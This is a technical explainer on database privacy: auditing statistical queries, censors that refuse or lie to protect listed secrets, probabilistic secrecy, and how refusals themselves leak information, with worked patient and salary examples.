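Kleinberg and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for one-dimensional range queries, which cover consecutive records in a single order. Suppose a clinic lists its patients by age and reports that exactly one of the three youngest has a disease, and that exactly two of the second, third and fourth youngest have it. The second group replaces the youngest patient with the fourth youngest, and its count is higher by one. So the fourth youngest has the disease and the youngest does not, but row reduction would not detect this disclosure.

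The fence posts help explain why a computer can find every such case quickly. Each query gives the difference between the running totals at two posts, and each patient adds either 0 or 1 between neighboring posts. A computer can find the most and the least each patient could add with the method it uses to find the shortest route through a road network. Because the query answers and the bounds of 0 and 1 are whole numbers, the most and the least are whole numbers too. If they are equal, the answers have exposed that patient. Li and colleagues proved, by a different argument, that one-dimensional range queries can still be audited efficiently when the records can hold any whole numbers.

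This approach stops working when users can combine two ranges, for instance to select everyone aged 30 to 40 with an income between $50,000 and $70,000. Most researchers would want to combine attributes in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that auditing two-dimensional range queries is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Their second algorithm handles any count queries but refuses some that are safe. According to Shmatikov, it relies on pairs of patients, called twins, who are included in exactly the same queries but only one of whom has the disease. Swapping their diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged, so no user can tell which twin is ill. If every patient has a twin, the answers reveal nobody's diagnosis. The auditor only has to compare the lists of queries that include each patient, which is quick, and refuse any query that would leave someone without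 a twin.

Each pair of twins provides two sets of records that fit the answers and differ on a patient, which is the short evidence described earlier. Such evidence can also exist without twins. Suppose the database reports one case among *a* and *b*, then one among *b* and *c*. Either *b* alone has the disease, or *a* and *c* both do, so the answers don't determine anyone's bit. The cautious auditor would still refuse the second query, because *b* would be the only patient in both groups and so would have no twin.

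The method becomes very restrictive when a disease is rare. The answered queries sort patients into cells. Two patients share a cell if the same queries include them. Every occupied cell needs at least one sick patient and one healthy one, so a database of 1,000 patients with ten cases can have at most ten cells. Questions about sex, smoking and age over 50 could divide the patients into eight cells. A fourth question that split every cell would make sixteen, so the auditor would have to refuse it. Even the first three might be too many if the ten cases were spread so unevenly that a cell had none. Kleinberg and colleagues warned that the algorithm "may be too restrictive".

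### Which kinds of question are easy to audit

Other statistics can be easier to audit than sums. Kleinberg and colleagues also considered databases of ordinary numbers that report the largest value in a group. If the highest salary among persons 1 and 2 is 9, and the highest among persons 1 and 3 is 4, then person 1 earns at most 4, so person 2 must earn 9. In general, the auditor records, for each person, the lowest maximum reported for any group that includes them. A query exposes somebody when only one member of the group could have the value it returned, which is quick to check.

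Combining two kinds of query can make auditing hard even when each kind is easy to audit by itself. Chin (1986), in *Security problems on inference control for SUM, MAX, and MIN queries*, showed this for sums and maximums of real numbers. The Boolean result helps explain why. If two values have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, one of them must be 1 and the other 0. If a user asks for the sum and maximum of each pair and every answer is 1, then every value must be 0 or 1, and auditing the sums that follow is as hard as auditing yes-or-no records.

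Jonsson and Krokhin looked for a general rule covering every kind of question about values drawn from a finite list. They treated each answer as a constraint on the records. To check whether a patient's value could be 3, an auditor can add the constraint "this value is 3" and ask whether any set of records satisfies all the constraints. If the auditor can answer that question efficiently for every value, then auditing is also efficient. They also proved that if the question is hard for even one value, then so is the general auditing problem, in which the auditor may ask whether the answers have narrowed a record to any given number of possibilities.

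The following table combines their results with those above.

| Statistic reported | Stored values | Checking for exposed values |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | Any real numbers | Efficient |
| Sums | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Sums over one-dimensional ranges | 0 or 1 | Efficient |
| Whether a sum is odd or even | 0 or 1 | Efficient |
| Maximums only, or minimums only | Any finite list | Efficient |
| Maximums and minimums together | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
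| Medians | 0 or 1 | coNP-complete |
| Sums and maximums together | Any real numbers | NP-hard |

Odd-or-even answers are easy to audit because row reduction works perfectly in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The difficulty of auditing depends as much on the stored values as on the type of question. Jonsson and Krokhin showed that geometric means, which depend on the product of the values, are efficient to audit if every value is 0 or 1. A product of 0 reveals only that at least one value is 0, and a product of 1 reveals that all are 1. If the values are 1 or 2, the product reveals how many are 2, so the auditor has to solve the same problem as for sums of bits.

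Detecting partial compromise can also be harder than detecting full compromise. For an attribute with three possible values, Jonsson and Krokhin constructed a set of permitted questions for which an auditor can efficiently check whether the answers reveal a value exactly, but checking whether they narrow it to at most two possibilities is coNP-complete. Preventing users from ruling out a diagnosis for a patient, as in the example of Mr. X, could therefore take much more computation than only preventing them from learning the exact diagnosis.

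Their proof that every case in the classification was either efficient or coNP-complete originally depended on a conjecture about constraint satisfaction problems, which involve deciding whether any values satisfy a list of constraints. The conjecture was that each type of constraint problem is either in P or NP-complete. It was known to hold for attributes with up to three values. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved it for all finite lists of values in 2017, and the blog Computational Complexity now states it as fact. The classification therefore holds without the assumption, and no kind of question in it has an intermediate difficulty.

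### What a hardness result rules out

These results concern the worst case, so they do not imply that an ordinary history is hard to check. If P and NP differ, no auditor of Boolean sums can answer every safe query, refuse every unsafe one and run efficiently on every possible history. But when the queries cover large groups and the counts are middling, many sets of records usually fit the answers, and a computer may quickly confirm that each patient's value could be either 0 or 1. Li and colleagues make a similar point about whole-number data, for which general search methods often work well in practice. Cryptographers need problems that are also hard in typical cases, and later proofs about filtering language model prompts rely on such problems.

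An auditor can also avoid the difficulty by giving up some useful answers. It could spend ten seconds searching for an alternative diagnosis for each patient, and refuse the query unless it found one for every patient. Every answer it released would be safe from full compromise, assuming that the refusals themselves revealed nothing, but it would also refuse some harmless queries that it had not had time to clear. In the extreme case, the auditor refuses everything, which takes no computation. Fast and safe auditing is therefore possible, but hardness limits how helpful it can be.

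Extracting a secret from a complicated set of answers may be as hard for the user as detecting it is for the auditor, but this offers only limited protection. The auditor has to decide while the user waits, and the user can then work on the answers for years, with better computers and new facts from elsewhere. Releasing answers merely because the auditor could not find a leak would therefore be risky.

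In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Under this hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of yes-or-no variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. This minimum doubles each time a fixed number of variables is added. The hypothesis gave researchers a reason to expect fully exponential running times for many other hard problems, including those they could restate as auditing problems.

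In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, explains that the new algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by 2 raised to a power of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis separately, with a result found by an internal Claude model. Both algorithms also count the solutions. An auditor could use these counts to calculate the share of possible records in which a patient has the disease, which measures partial compromise.

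The OpenAI algorithm applies directly to Boolean auditing if no query covers more than some fixed number of people, because each answer then translates into constraints the algorithm accepts. For those histories, the worst-case running time is no longer fully exponential, but it is still far above any fixed power of *n*. The auditing results depend on P and NP being different, not on the refuted hypothesis. That difference remains unproved, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes. The case for believing it, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), is that many people have failed to find an efficient method for any NP-complete problem, and that an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

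An operator would notice no difference with the new algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time begins to save work over trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many to fit in any computer's memory.

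## 1983 to 2006: protecting designated secrets by refusing or lying

The audit expert protects every value in a column of numbers. Military and intelligence agencies needed a different kind of protection because their databases held many kinds of facts, only some of them secret, and users with clearance could open individual records. In the mid-1990s, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues reviewed the research on such databases in *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*, a technical report for the US National Computer Security Center. They describe two ways users can learn secrets without opening a secret record.

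In the *inference problem*, a user deduces classified information from unclassified information. In the *aggregation problem*, a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, where each entry is unclassified but the whole book is secret. A report that one circuit in a network has failed is harmless, but a list of every failed circuit could show an attacker which remaining link to cut. An oracle AI faces the same aggregation problem when someone assembles a poison recipe from its separate answers.

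Some aggregation problems have a simple solution. If the names of companies and government agencies are public but which company works for which agency is secret, the designer can put the pairings in a separate table with a higher classification. Nobody has found a comparable solution when the danger comes from the quantity of similar items. Ashby and colleagues imagine a technology company whose secret research fields an outsider could guess from its employees' degrees. The degrees reveal little individually but a lot together, and it is unclear whether the limit should be ten employees, a tenth of the staff or everyone on one project.

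An operator could divide 1,000 records into ten blocks and let each user open three, but many users would then be unable to open records they needed for their work. Some researchers considered such quantity rules fundamentally unsound. Ashby and colleagues advise operators to first identify which fact the rule should protect. For the telephone book, that fact might be the size of the agency, the strength of one department or the identity of certain employees, and each would need a different limit.

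### Looking for leaks at design time and at query time

A designer can search for inferences before anyone uses the database. DISSECT, a prototype from the research institute SRI International, looked for pieces of information connected by two routes with different classifications. Suppose the table showing which client pays for which project is secret, but one open table links projects to employees and another links employees to clients. A user can follow the open tables from project to client. DISSECT would report the route, and the designer could raise the classification of one of its links. However, people who need the reclassified data lose access to it, and some data are already public and cannot be reclassified.

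A check at query time can account for what each user has actually seen. The LOCK Data Views project designed a system that recorded which files had contributed to answers given to users with low clearance. Once those files were enough to reveal a secret, the system would raise the classification of the next result or of the file itself. Ashby and colleagues thought such auditing might be too cumbersome in practice. Like the audit expert, it could not deal with collusion, and it depended on how long the operator kept the history.

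A design tool follows links between tables, and a query monitor tracks only what users have asked, so neither can account for facts that nobody has recorded in the system. For example, a reader can work out an army's fighting strength from its list of units by learning elsewhere what each type of unit can do. Ashby and colleagues report a consensus that no general solution is possible, because no system can account for all outside knowledge and human reasoning.

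Marks proposed a partial way around this in 1994. The operator checks whether the stored data are consistent with any rule leading from the open fact to the secret one, and so doesn't have to anticipate a user's reasoning. If everyone in the database with a degree in acoustics works on submarines, a user might know a reason for the connection, so the operator should treat the degree as revealing. If one acoustics graduate works on something else, no valid argument can lead from the degree to the project. However, the test also flags coincidences, works only if both facts are in the database, and doesn't prevent good guesses. If 49 of 50 acoustics graduates work on submarines, no strict rule exists, but a user who guesses that a given graduate does will usually be right.

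### A censor that keeps track of what the user knows

*Controlled query evaluation* is a method of protecting named secrets while users ask questions. The operator writes down the secrets as logical statements and starts a log of everything the user is assumed to know already. The system adds each answer to this log. Before the system replies to a new question, a program called the *censor* checks whether the log and the reply together would imply a secret.

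Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet introduced the approach in *Answering queries without revealing secrets* (1983), with a censor that refuses dangerous questions. Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, in *Foundations of secure deductive databases* (1995), had the system give false answers instead, which the literature calls lying. From 2000, Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti compared the two strategies, and their *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (2002) brought refusal, lying and a mixture of both into one framework.

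*Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of the health record of a patient called Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The user, who might be her employer, knows that a broken arm means she can do little work and that a broken leg means high costs. The secret is that Lisa both can do little work and will cost a lot. The user may learn either fact by itself.

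The employer asks whether her arm is broken. A "yes" implies that she can do little work but implies nothing about costs, so the censor permits it. The employer then asks about her leg. Another "yes" would imply high costs and reveal the whole secret, so the censor has to withhold it. If the employer had asked about the leg first, the censor would have confirmed that it was broken and withheld the answer about her arm.

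### Why harmless answers need refusing too

A system that refuses only when the true answer would reveal a secret can give the secret away by refusing. Suppose an employer asks whether a person's leg is broken, and only a broken leg is secret. If the leg is healthy, the system answers "no", so an employer who knows the rule can infer from a refusal that the leg is broken.

The censor therefore has to refuse the question about the leg whether the leg is broken or not. The general rule has three steps:

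1. If the log already implies the true answer, give it.
2. Otherwise, add "yes" to the log and check whether a secret follows, then do the same with "no". If either reply would reveal a secret, refuse.
3. In all other cases, give the true answer.

The first step prevents pointless refusals. If the log already contains the fact that Lisa's arm is broken, adding the answer "no" would make it contradictory. A contradiction logically implies every statement, including the secrets, so without this step the censor would refuse to repeat what it had already told the user.

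The method is safe in that, for every secret and every series of questions, another possible database fits what the user knew at the start, produces the same replies and makes the secret false. In Lisa's case, this is a record with a broken arm, a healthy leg and low costs. The employer would still have heard "yes" and then a refusal, so the employer cannot tell from the replies which record is real. Work on auditing in 2005 turned the idea behind the extra refusals into a general requirement for statistical databases.

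The requirement becomes stricter when the database may lack information and reply "I don't know". Biskup and Weibert illustrate this in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* with a man named Jim, who goes to a soccer match when he is supposed to be doing housework. When his wife later asks whether his team won, he must hide both the result and the fact that he knows it. A censor that refused only when it knew the answer would reveal that knowledge by refusing, so it must also refuse when it doesn't know. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, they worked out which extra refusals such databases need and proved that their censor uses as few as possible.

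### Why lies must protect every secret at once

A lying censor never refuses to answer. When the employer asks about Lisa's leg, it replies that the leg is not broken. If the employer then asks whether her costs are high, a true answer would let the employer work out the secret, so the censor has to lie again. It logs its lies as if they were true so that later answers stay consistent with them.

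Lying can fail if the censor protects each secret separately. Suppose a job applicant has cancer but not AIDS, and each diagnosis is a secret. The user asks whether the applicant has at least one of the two. The censor answers "yes", which is true and does not reveal which. The user then asks whether the applicant has AIDS. A truthful "no" would imply cancer, and the lie "yes" would assert the other secret, so the censor has no safe answer. Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, call this a "hopeless situation".

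To avoid it, a lying censor must never let the user conclude that at least one of the secrets is true, a statement logicians call a *disjunction*. The censor therefore has to lie in reply to the user's first question and say that the applicant has neither disease.

With this stricter rule, a safe reply always exists. If the log would imply the disjunction whether "yes" or "no" were added, the log must already imply it, since one of the two replies has to be true. But the censor never lets the log imply the disjunction. This also keeps the log from becoming contradictory, because a contradictory log would imply every statement, including the disjunction.

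A combined censor lies when only the lie is safe and refuses when neither the true answer nor the lie is safe. Because it can refuse in the hopeless situation, it can protect each secret separately. The table shows how the three censors handle the two examples, with the questions asked in the order shown.

| Question | True answer | Refusing censor | Lying censor | Combined censor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
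| Is Lisa's arm broken? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is her leg broken? | Yes | Refuses | No (false) | No (false) |
| The same question, if her leg were healthy | No | Refuses | No | No |
| Does the applicant have AIDS or cancer? | Yes | Yes | No (false) | Yes |
| Does the applicant have AIDS? | No | Refuses | No | Refuses |
| Does the applicant have cancer? | Yes | Refuses | No (false) | Refuses |

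### Choosing between refusing and lying

Neither strategy always gives more true answers. The lying censor can tell the truth about a healthy leg where the refusing censor has to refuse to answer. The refusing censor can truthfully confirm that the applicant has either AIDS or cancer, while the lying censor has to deny it. That confirmation may do harm, since an employer who hears it can reject the applicant without knowing which disease it is. The censor protects only the secrets the operator has listed, so an operator who wants to hide the either-or fact must add it to the list.

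Refusal is better than lying when people will act on the answers. Biskup and Weibert mention military systems and hospitals, where doctors and nurses choose medication based on the records. A censor that refuses gives only true answers, but users notice when it withholds something.

Lying conceals this from users who don't know the censor's rule. It misleads only those users, who may include honest people relying on the answer. A user who knows both the rule and the list of secrets can work out that the censor would have denied the broken leg whether or not it was true, and so learns as little as from a refusal.

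Lying also cannot protect certain secrets. If an employer must not learn whether an applicant is male, both "male" and "not male" are secret. A lying censor has to protect the disjunction of the secrets, but "male or not male" is true of everybody, and the user knows it before asking anything. An employer who knew that the system always lied about sex could reverse the answer. Refusal works because the censor can refuse the question for every applicant.

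The comparison changes again if users don't know which facts are secret. In *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, Biskup (2000) compared refusing with lying in this case, under policies that conceal whether a statement is true or false. Biskup concluded that refusal could give more useful answers while preserving the same secrets.

All three censors need a lot of computation. Even when every statement is built from simple yes-or-no facts, deciding whether a log implies a secret is coNP-complete, as is auditing Boolean sums. In languages that also allow statements about "every" or "some" record, no procedure is certain to finish. Biskup describes versions for ordinary databases that restrict the permitted statements so that the check always finishes, but notes that standard theorem-proving software still slows down badly on some of them.

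Like the audit expert, the censor also cannot account for outside knowledge that the operator has not recorded, and users with separate logs can get around it by pooling their answers. If one user asks about Lisa's arm and another asks about her leg, each gets the answer "yes".

Later research has tried to remove the dependence on the order of questions. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) studied databases combined with an ontology, a set of general rules about the subject. It defines a censor as optimal if no other safe censor gives all the same answers and more. Lisa's record has two such censors, one that reveals the arm injury and what follows from it and one that does the same for the leg injury, and the policy favors neither. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) examines, among other methods, releasing only what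 every optimal censor would release. For Lisa, this means revealing neither injury, so the user gets fewer answers but nobody has to choose arbitrarily between the two censors.

### From possible to probable

Controlled query evaluation counts a secret as safe if it could still be false, however unlikely that is. In *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, Miklau and Suciu (2006) show that this standard misses partial disclosures. In their example, a company wants to hide its employees' phone numbers. It gives Bob a list of names and departments, and gives Carol a list of departments and phone numbers. If each department has four employees, Bob and Carol can combine their lists and guess anyone's number with a 25% chance of being right, though they cannot be certain of it.

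A standard based on probability would detect this. In 1986, Dorothy Denning and Morgenstern suggested measuring how much one piece of information reduces uncertainty about another, but they considered this difficult or impossible to calculate. Miklau and Suciu instead asked when the reduction is exactly zero, which can be determined by logic without using probabilities.

They call the published information a *view* and the confidential information the *secret query*. Their model assigns a probability to every record that could exist and assumes that each one is in the database or not independently of the rest. A secret query *S* is secure with respect to a view *V* if, for every possible answer *s* and every possible content *v* of the view,

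P(*S* = *s*) = P(*S* = *s*, given that *V* = *v*)

This means the secret and the view are statistically independent. Claude Shannon had used the same condition to define perfect secrecy for codes, where an eavesdropper who intercepts an encoded message must learn nothing about its contents.

A small example shows how strict this is. Suppose the only possible names are Ann and Ben and the only possible phone extensions are 1 and 2, so there are four possible records of a name and an extension. If each record is present independently with probability ½, there are 16 equally likely databases. The company publishes the names and keeps the list of extensions secret.

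Before publication, the probability that extension 1 is the only one in use is 3/16, because this is true only if the database contains Ann with 1, Ben with 1, or both, and nothing else. The company then publishes the list of names, which contains only Ben. Three databases remain possible: Ben has extension 1, extension 2, or both. Extension 1 is the only one in use in one of them, so the probability rises to 1/3. The list includes no phone numbers, but it gives some information about how many records there are, which affects which extensions are likely to appear.

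By contrast, publishing the names of people with extension 2 reveals nothing about who has extension 1. The probability that Ann alone has extension 1 stays at ¼ whatever the list contains.

Miklau and Suciu found a general test that explains the difference. A record is *critical* for a query if removing it from some possible database would change the query's answer. They proved that a secret is secure for every choice of probabilities exactly when no record is critical for both the secret and the view. In the insecure example, all four records are critical for both lists. In the secure example, two records are critical for the view and the other two for the secret.

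The central step of the proof treats the probability that a yes-or-no query is true as a polynomial in the probabilities of the individual records. Two queries are independent only if the probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities. If a record with probability *x* can affect both answers, that product contains *x*². The probability that both are true cannot contain *x*², because each record is either present or absent and so contributes only a factor of *x* or 1 − *x* to the probability of any database. The two expressions therefore differ for some choice of probabilities.

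This standard solves two problems that the earlier methods could not solve. A secret that is secure against each of several views is also secure against all of them together, so recipients learn nothing about it by pooling their views. The operator also decides whether to publish from the wording of the queries alone, so a refusal cannot reveal anything about the records.

Deciding exactly whether a secret is secure is very hard in the worst case. For a common kind of query that joins conditions with "and", Miklau and Suciu proved the problem complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP. No efficient method is known even for a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly. But the difficulty grows with the length of the queries, not the size of the database, and most queries are short. A quick test is to compare each condition in the secret with each condition in the view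 and reject the view if one record could satisfy both. The test sometimes rejects a safe view, but Miklau and Suciu expected this to be rare.

### How much perfect secrecy forbids

Few useful views pass. A list of employees in management passes when the secret is who works in human resources. But even this list fails if the user knows that each employee has only one department, because the user can then tell that no one on it works in human resources.

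If the user knows anything about how many records the database contains, no view is secure except in trivial cases. For example, a user might know that a hospital's patient database is more likely to hold between 100 and 1,000 patients than two or a million. When the total is limited, learning that one record is present makes other records slightly less likely to be present. An encrypted copy of a table is also insecure, because it reveals how many rows the table has.

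Totals and averages also fail this standard if they include a record that matters to the secret, so a statistical database that met it could publish nothing about the people it protects. Miklau and Suciu therefore leave totals and averages out of their analysis and recommend the methods designed for statistical databases.

Prior knowledge can occasionally help. If only one record is critical for both the view and the secret, the operator can announce whether that record exists. The view then reveals nothing further about the secret. This makes sense only if the operator is willing to disclose that fact.

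Miklau and Suciu accept that their standard rejects many views that people reasonably consider safe, and describe two ways to relax it. One measures the leak as the largest relative increase in the probability of any secret answer. In their model, if a company expects 200 employees spread over many departments, revealing that a certain department exists raises the probability that a given name goes with a given phone number by at most about one part in 200. The other, developed with Nilesh Dalvi, assumes that the database stays about the same size while the number of possible names and values grows without limit. A view is acceptable if the probability of the secret still shrinks to zero even for someone who has seen the view, as it does for someone guessing at random whether a John Smith works for the company.

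Both relaxations lose the guarantee against pooling. Views that each leak very little can together leak a great deal, so an operator who allows small leaks has to track their total.

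## 2005: how refusals leak information, and how to refuse without leaking

Suppose a user asks for the total of three confidential numbers and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses. The user can now work out that all three numbers are 5.

Suppose a user knows that three people's numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses to answer. The largest number must be at least 5. If it were more than 5, for instance 9, the user would not know whose number it was, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. If it were exactly 5, all three numbers would have to be 5, and an answer would expose everyone's number. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

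Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) used this example in *Simulatable auditing* to show that a test designed for a finished list of answers can fail when an auditor applies it to each new question. Most earlier work had treated these two tasks, called offline and online auditing, as interchangeable, according to a survey by Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2008) in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*. But if an online auditor uses the true answer to decide whether to refuse, its refusals depend on the confidential records and can reveal information about them. The refusing censors of logical databases already made extra refusals to prevent this leak, while research on sums and maximums had overlooked it.

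A refusal can also expose people whom the refused question did not cover. In another of Nissim's examples, every value lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor has to stop users from narrowing any value to a range about one unit wide. The user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. The sum must therefore be very low or very high, which puts both values between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values. The auditor answers 50, since that sum by itself reveals little about either value. But the second value cannot be 99 or more if the sum is 50, so the first two values are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. The auditor missed this because its history included its answers but not its refusals.

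### Two attacks that collect refusals

Kenthapadi and colleagues also showed how a user could exploit the leak systematically. One attack works on an auditor that reports the largest value in a set of records unless the true answer would expose somebody. The user divides the records into groups of four and works on each group separately.

In the college database from *The Tracker*, one group might be Adams, Baker, Cook and Dodd. The user asks for the highest salary among the four and gets 25. The user then drops one person at random, say Adams, and asks again. The answer is still 25, so at least one of the other three earns 25. Next the user drops Cook and asks about Baker and Dodd. Both earn 15, and answering 15 would show that Cook earns 25, so the auditor refuses. The user learns Cook's salary anyway, because the auditor would have answered if Baker or Dodd had earned 25.

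The attack succeeds if either of the two people dropped is the best paid of the four. When nobody ties for the top salary, the chance of this is one in two, so on average the user learns one salary from every two groups of four. That is 12.5% of the database, or one and a half of the college's twelve salaries. Groups of four work best for the attacker. The same method reveals about 11% of the records with groups of three and 12% with groups of five.

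The second attack recovers a whole database of yes-or-no records. The auditor refuses a count only if the answers would reveal a patient's diagnosis. The user goes down the list of patients and asks how many in each neighboring pair have the disease. If one of the two has it, the auditor answers 1, because that doesn't reveal which one. If both or neither have it, the auditor refuses, because the answer would reveal both diagnoses. Either way, the user learns whether the two patients have the same diagnosis.

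The following table shows the attack on four patients, of whom only the first is ill.

| Patients in the question | True count | Reply | What the user infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 1 | Their diagnoses differ |
| Second and third | 0 | Refusal | Their diagnoses are the same |
| Third and fourth | 0 | Refusal | Their diagnoses are the same |
| First, third and fourth | 1 | 1 | Only the first is ill |

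After three questions, the only remaining possibilities are that the first patient alone is ill or that the other three are. The last question distinguishes them, since the count would be 1 in one case and 2 in the other. The auditor allows it because, if the refusals are ignored, the two answers on record still fit three sets of diagnoses, and no patient has the same diagnosis in all three.

The attack scales to 1,000 patients with 999 questions about pairs and one about three well-chosen patients. It works as long as the questions about pairs produce at least one answer and two refusals, which is nearly certain in a long list with a mixture of diagnoses. Kenthapadi concludes in his thesis that an attacker could use some previously proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

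### Why random refusals do not help

Refusing some harmless questions at random, to disguise the meaningful refusals, makes the user less certain but does not stop the leak. In the attack on salaries, the first person dropped from a group of four has a 25% chance of being the best paid. If the auditor refuses a tenth of harmless questions as well as all the dangerous ones, a refusal raises that chance to 77%. If it refuses half of the harmless questions, a refusal still raises the chance to 40%, and honest users lose half their answers.

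In their survey, Nabar and colleagues add the practical objection that a user could repeat a refused question until the auditor answered it, and would know that a question that never got an answer was dangerous. To prevent this, the auditor has to remember its random refusals and recognize a refused question when it is reworded, a problem Denning also had with random samples. Depending on the query language, deciding whether two questions are equivalent may be intractable, and for some languages no procedure can always do it.

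### Simulatable auditors

The leak occurs because the auditor bases its decision on the true answer to the new question, which the user has not seen. Kenthapadi and colleagues addressed this by defining a *simulatable* auditor, whose decision uses only what the user already has: the earlier questions, the replies to them and the new question. Formally, a second program given only this information must always reach the same decision as the auditor.

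A user could run that second program themselves and know in advance whether the auditor would refuse, so they would learn nothing from a refusal. The idea comes from cryptography, where one way to prove that a message leaks nothing is to show that its recipient could have produced it without help.

Each answer narrows the possible databases to those that would have given the same answer. A refusal from the older kind of auditor also narrows them, and in the opening example it leaves only one. With a simulatable auditor, every database that fits the earlier answers would have led to the same refusal, so the refusal rules out none of them. The auditor can therefore leave refused questions out of its history, and the operator can publish the auditor's program without weakening it.

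One general method produces such an auditor. For every database that fits the earlier answers, the auditor works out the answer to the new question, and it refuses if any of those answers would expose somebody. In the opening example, it always refuses to give the largest number once the user has the total, because one possible answer, 5, would expose all three. It has to refuse even if the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, when the true answer would be harmless. If it refused only when the true answer was harmful, a refusal would reveal that the numbers were 5, 5 and 5.

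*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, a set of slides on later work, applies the same remedy to a single secret such as a person's age. Its policy rejects a question if the asker would then give the true age a probability above 0.15. Suppose the asker thinks every age from 21 to 40 is equally likely and asks whether the person is 25 or under. A "yes" would leave five ages with a probability of 0.2 each, which breaks the limit, while a "no" would leave fifteen with less than 0.07 each. If the system rejected the question only when the person was 25 or under, a rejection would reveal as much as a "yes". The system therefore has to check the limit for every possible age and reject the question whatever the person's true age is.

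Some of the older methods were already simulatable. The rules on query size and overlap don't use the answers, and neither does the audit expert for sums of real numbers, whose test depends only on who is in each group. All this assumes that the user knows who is in each group. If a user asks for the average salary of female statisticians without knowing how many there are, a refusal under the size rule reveals that there are very few, or that nearly everyone in the database is one.

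When records hold yes-or-no values, any count could expose somebody, so a simulatable auditor that must never allow a full compromise has to refuse every question.

### A max auditor that never looks at the true answer

For maximums, Kenthapadi and colleagues found a simulatable auditor that is both useful and fast. The largest value in a new group could be any number, so the auditor cannot try every possible answer. Only the new answer's position among the earlier ones matters, so the auditor tries one number for each position: below all of them, equal to one of them, between two neighbors or above all of them. If the earlier answers include *l* different values, that makes 2*l* + 1 trials.

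The auditor checks each trial answer with Kleinberg and colleagues' test for maximums, which counts a person as exposed if they are the only member of a group who could have the group's maximum. If no member could have it, the trial answer is impossible. The auditor refuses the question if any possible answer would expose somebody.

Suppose a user asks three questions about five people. The user first asks for the largest value among all five and gets 10, then asks for the largest among the first three. The third question is about the third and fourth people.

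If the second answer was 10, the auditor tries 9, 10 and 11 as answers to the third question. An answer of 11 is impossible. An answer of 9 would mean that the first or second person has 10 and the third or fourth has 9, without showing which person in each pair. An answer of 10 would not reveal anyone's value either. The auditor therefore answers the question.

If the second answer was 8, the first three people have at most 8, and the fourth or fifth has 10. The auditor now makes five trials.

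| Trial answer to the third question | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 7 | The fifth person must have 10 |
| 8 | The fifth person must have 10 |
| 9 | The fourth person must have 9 and the fifth 10 |
| 10 | The fourth person must have 10 |
| 11 | Impossible |

Every possible answer would expose somebody, so the auditor refuses. Its decision depends on whether the second answer was 10 or 8, but the user knows that answer and can predict the decision.

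This auditor defeats the attack on groups of four. After giving the highest salary in a group, it refuses every question that leaves out just one member, no matter which one. It still answers a question that leaves out two members, because a lower answer would not show which of the two earns the most.

Its guarantee can fail if users have information that the auditor lacks. Suppose the second and third answers in the example are both 10, and the user knows that no two people have the same value. Only the third person belongs to both groups, so that person's value must be 10. The auditor would not detect this disclosure because it allows for ties.

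### Measuring how far beliefs shift

These auditors prevent only full compromise, so Kenthapadi and colleagues also defined partial compromise in terms of probability. They assumed that the confidential values come from a probability distribution that the auditor and the user both know. For each person *i* and each range of values *I*, they compared the probability that the person's value *x*ᵢ lies in that range before and after the answers:

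1 − λ ≤ P(*x*ᵢ in *I*, given the answers) / P(*x*ᵢ in *I*) ≤ 1/(1 − λ)

The operator chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, the ratio has to stay between 0.8 and 1.25, so a user who starts with a 20% belief that a colleague earns between $50,000 and $60,000 may finish with anything from 16% to 25%. The lower limit matters because ruling something out is also a disclosure, as it was for the patient who turned out not to have schizophrenia. In their survey, Nabar and colleagues write the limits slightly differently, as 1/(1 + λ) and 1 + λ. They also explain that the rule can cover only ranges that are reasonably likely to begin with, because if it covered even the tiniest ranges, the auditor could not answer any queries.

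The guarantee is defined as a game. The user asks up to *T* questions, choosing each after seeing the earlier replies, and wins if the ratio for any person and any range goes outside the limits. The auditor is private if no user can win with a probability above δ, another small number that the operator chooses. Allowing this small risk lets the auditor answer questions that a stricter one would have to refuse. For example, a group of 500 patients could all be healthy, but the auditor can ignore that possibility if the disease is common enough.

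To decide on a question, the auditor runs a simulation:

1. It draws a random database that fits all the earlier answers.
2. It works out how that database would answer the new question.
3. It estimates how far this answer would shift the user's beliefs about each person.
4. It repeats these steps many times and refuses if more than a small share of the trial answers would shift some belief too far.

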